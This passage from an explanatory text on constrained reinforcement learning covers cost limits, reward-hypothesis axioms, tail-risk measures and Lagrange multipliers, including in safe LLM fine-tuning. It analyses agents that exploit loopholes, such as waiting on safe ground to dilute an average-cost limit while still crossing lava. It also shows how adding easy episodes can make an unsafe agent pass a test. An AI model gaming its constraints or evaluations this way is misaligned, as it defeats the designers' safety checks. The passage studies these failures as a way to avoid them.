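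Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can pass this test only if the designer's ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate goals. A cost limit does not produce such a ranking except in trivial cases, such as a limit that every policy meets. In the two-action task, suppose the designer ranks policies over the limit by their cost and policies within it by their reward. The policies p = 1, 0.5, 0.31, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 are then in order from worst to best. The score from any single reward is linear in p, so it can only rank the policies from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, or all as equal.

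*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history. A fifth, about how preferences change when the same step comes before two histories, lets the reward depend on the latest step alone.

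Cost limits break one of the four standard axioms, called independence. It requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds. In the two-action task, let A be the policy p = 0.3 and B the policy p = 1. The designer prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the agent takes the safe action 70% of the time and otherwise follows A or B. With A, the overall chance of the risky action is 0.09, and with B it is 0.3. Both are within the limit and B earns more, so the designer now prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with four possible histories.

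So no reward can fully express a limit on average cost, even if the reward depends on the agent's whole history. Whether the reversal makes sense depends on the harm. If each risky action does a fixed amount of damage, acting safely at other times doesn't reduce that damage, so it seems odd for the choice between A and B to depend on what the agent does at those times. The limit may then just be a substitute for a penalty whose size nobody could agree on. But if the total matters, as with the capacity of an electricity grid, the reversal makes sense, because the amount one policy may use depends on how much is left.

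Some safety requirements are hard to state as either a constraint or a reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state. This requirement concerns what the agent could do, whereas a reward depends on what it actually does. The designer could penalise every state with no way back, but would first have to work out which states those are. Cost functions have the same difficulty, since they take the same inputs as rewards.

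### Wrong costs and wrong limits

Designers write cost functions by hand, as they do rewards, and an agent can exploit a mistake in either. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen cost can lead to unforeseen behaviour. They measure cost as an average over all steps in a batch of experience, which may leave a loophole. An agent that crosses one lava square in a 50-step route has a cost rate of 2%, above the 1% limit. If it then waits on safe ground for another 50 steps, the rate falls to 1%, although it still crosses the lava every time.

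The designer could instead count the episodes in which the agent touches lava at all. Waiting would no longer help, but after the first contact the agent would have no reason to avoid lava for the rest of the episode.

Limits can also be hard to choose. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work on simulated robots in which researchers first trained an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical, then set the limits. A limit chosen this way reflects how agents already behave, not how much harm is acceptable. The PointGoal results showed that the choice of limit can also determine whether the agent earns much reward.

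An impossible limit can ruin training. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, and replaced this with an achievable requirement after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that learning had broken down. They prevented this breakdown by making the weights on the reward and the constraints add up to 1, but this leaves the reward with almost no weight when many constraints are unmet.

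### Safe episodes that pay for unsafe ones

Even with the right cost and a sensible limit, an average lets harmless episodes offset harmful ones. In Szepesvári's left-right example, each start on the right adds 1 to the second reward, and moving right from the left, the harmful move, subtracts 1. The average must be at least 0. (In terms of cost, a start on the right costs 0, staying on the left costs 1, the harmful move costs 2, and the limit is 1.)

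Let β be the share of episodes that start on the left, and q the probability that the agent stays there. The requirement becomes

(1 − β) − β(1 − q) ≥ 0, or q ≥ (2β − 1)/β

| Share of episodes starting on the left (β) | Required chance of staying (q) | Harmful moves allowed per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each episode that starts on the right offsets one harmful move, even though the agent has no decision to make in it. If β is below 0.5, these episodes offset more harm than the agent would do by moving every time. Yet an agent on the left faces the same choice, and would do the same harm, whatever β is. A fixed weight on the second reward removes this dependence on β. The agent always stays if the weight is above 1 and always moves if it is below 1.

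The same policy can also break the requirement if its starting positions change. An agent trained at β = 0.5 learns to make the harmful move every time. If it later starts on the left in three episodes out of four, its average falls to −0.5. Similarly, someone testing an unsafe agent could make it pass by adding enough easy episodes. In the cancellation that hides violations during training, the average is over different policies, whereas here it is over safe and unsafe episodes of a single policy.

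### Limits on states, episodes and tail risk

Designers can prevent this kind of offsetting with a stricter limit, the strictest being a limit on the cost in each state. If an episode has 40 steps and a total cost limit of 5, dividing the limit equally allows 0.125 per step. The agent could then never cross a pit with a cost of 1, even though the total limit allows five crossings. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, criticise such limits as too conservative.

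Other limits apply to whole episodes. The policies below all have an average cost of 2, but they carry very different risks:

| Measure | Cost of 2 in every episode | Cost of 20 in one episode in 10 | Cost of 200 in one episode in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of episodes above 2 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Average excess above 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 2 | 20 | 20 |

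A limit of 2 on every episode would allow only the first policy. A limit on the share of episodes above 2 is more flexible but ignores severity, so one disaster in 100 episodes counts as safer than ten smaller accidents. The other two measures capture large harms better. The average cost of the worst episodes is usually called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, though Jiang and colleagues use that name for the average excess.

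An agent can keep to a limit on each episode only if it tracks the cost incurred so far. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the state. The same square reached with a cost of 0 and with a cost of 1.3 becomes two different states, and the agent can act more carefully in the second. The earlier state-augmented agent, whose policy took λ as an input, also recorded past costs, but across policy updates instead of within an episode.

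The agent receives no penalty as long as its total cost stays within the limit. At the step where the total exceeds the limit, it receives a penalty of λ times the total so far, and after that λ times each new cost. An episode over the limit therefore loses λ times its total cost. No ordinary reward could do this without the extra information in the state. Skalse and Abate prove a related result for discount factors of at least 0.5, which implies that no reward on the original states can make large totals count more than proportionally in every possible history.

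With λ = 0, the agent ignores cost. As λ approaches infinity, the best policy never exceeds the limit in any episode, if such a policy exists. Jiang and colleagues also calculate a finite λ that guarantees an average cost within the limit. In the two-action task, their formula gives λ = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The guarantee doesn't cover reward, and at that weight the agent always takes the safe action and earns nothing.

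They also consider a fixed penalty for every episode that exceeds the cost limit. For each size of penalty, they prove that the resulting policy is optimal for some limit on the share of such episodes. But a designer who starts with a limit on that share may not find a matching penalty. In the two-action task, for example, requiring that at most 30% of runs have any cost is equivalent to the original limit, and no fixed penalty makes p = 0.3 the only optimal choice.

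Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of the new method on an 8-by-8 gridworld, where a short route to the goal crossed pits and a much longer one avoided them. Each pit had a cost between 1 and 1.5, and the limit on average cost was 2. Both versions met the limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards. A Lyapunov agent earned more, but its cost was more than twice the limit. The backward-value-function method learned more slowly and never met the limit. The new method also did well on a simulated highway. On a merging task with a limit on average excess, it did slightly better than a specialised method.

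These results suggest that tracking accumulated cost helps, but they don't show how well it prevents episodes from exceeding the limit, because the gridworld comparison covers only average costs. The comparison also doesn't include an agent with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

The penalty also needs tuning. In the gridworld, weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked, but 0.001 was little better than no penalty. During training, the method lowers λ by 5% whenever the worst recent episode is within the limit, and never raises it. Jiang and colleagues say that the starting value and minimum of λ may need tuning for each task.

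### How the solver brings the price back

An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier learns from reward minus λ times cost, not directly from the cost limit, so it can exploit the same mistakes as an agent trained with a fixed penalty weight. But the multiplier update keeps raising λ until the measured cost falls, whereas a designer using a fixed weight has to notice the problem and retrain the agent.

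A fixed weight can do better if it applies only to the excess. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes this for language models, penalising expected cost only when it is above the limit. In the two-action task, the agent would maximise

p − w × max(0, p − 0.3)

Any weight w above 1 is large enough to make p = 0.3 the only best policy. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about fixed weights, because the penalty depends on the policy's average cost and so isn't a reward for individual actions. The penalty switches on and off at the limit, though, so the agent would keep making small corrections. With w = 2 and steps of 0.1 in the log-odds, p would move back and forth across 0.3 by about 0.02.

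Multipliers behave much as they do in small CMDPs when researchers fine-tune language models under constraints, usually with one model scoring helpfulness as the reward and another scoring harm as the cost. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), λ rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. The run started from a model already trained at λ = 2 and lasted only 20 steps, too few to show whether λ would have kept oscillating. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimistic updates to the same kind of problem. Its objective also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which gives each λ a single best policy, much as entropy did in the two-action task. *Safe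 Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same property to reduce the problem to a search for λ alone. Ties between policies may therefore cause less trouble in language models than in small CMDPs.

### Failures of the solver and of the specification

In a small task, the designer can tell whether the solver or the specification is at fault by solving the CMDP exactly with a linear program. If the exact solution behaves badly, the cost, the limit or the form of the constraint is wrong. If only the trained agent behaves badly, the fault lies in training.

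By this test, oscillation is a failure of the solver. The linear program for the two-action task gives p = 0.3, and several of the damped methods settle at or near it. The specification contributes, because the limit on average cost creates the ties that sustain the oscillation, but a better update rule can stop the oscillation without changing the limit.

Some violations during training come from the solver, through the multiplier's initial climb and its oscillation. Others happen because the agent does not yet know what is unsafe, and no solver can rule these out without some prior knowledge. The specification also contributes, because a CMDP sets no limit on the policies the agent uses while learning. If violations during training matter, the designer has to make them part of the requirement.

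An overly cautious final policy is a failure of the solver if another policy within the limit earns more. This happened with Roy and colleagues' agent with five requirements. When they added a requirement to reach the goal, the new agent reached it and still met the other five, so the first agent had missed a better policy that was available to it.

Girgis and colleagues found another case in a 10-by-10 gridworld with lava and a battery that runs down. Their training method compares each attempt with a group of others by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the method combines reward and cost before this division, the balance between them depends on how much each varies. Suppose reward has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while cost has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are uncorrelated, their effective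 weights after the division are about 0.67 and 0.74, so cost counts slightly more than reward.

Agents trained this way kept both costs close to zero, although the limits allowed a rate of 1% and the multipliers were small. When the researchers standardised reward and cost separately before combining them, the costs rose towards their limits. The limits were the same in both cases, so the extra caution came from the training method.

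*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes excessive caution to a multiplier that responds too strongly. An overly strict limit can have the same effect. If the designer sets the limit at 0.05 when 0.3 would have been acceptable, even the exact solution to the two-action task earns a reward of only 0.05.

The harmful moves in the left-right example are also a failure of the specification, so better tuning cannot remove them. With β = 0.75, even a perfect solver would make 25 harmful moves in every 100 episodes, because the best policy the constraint allows makes that many.
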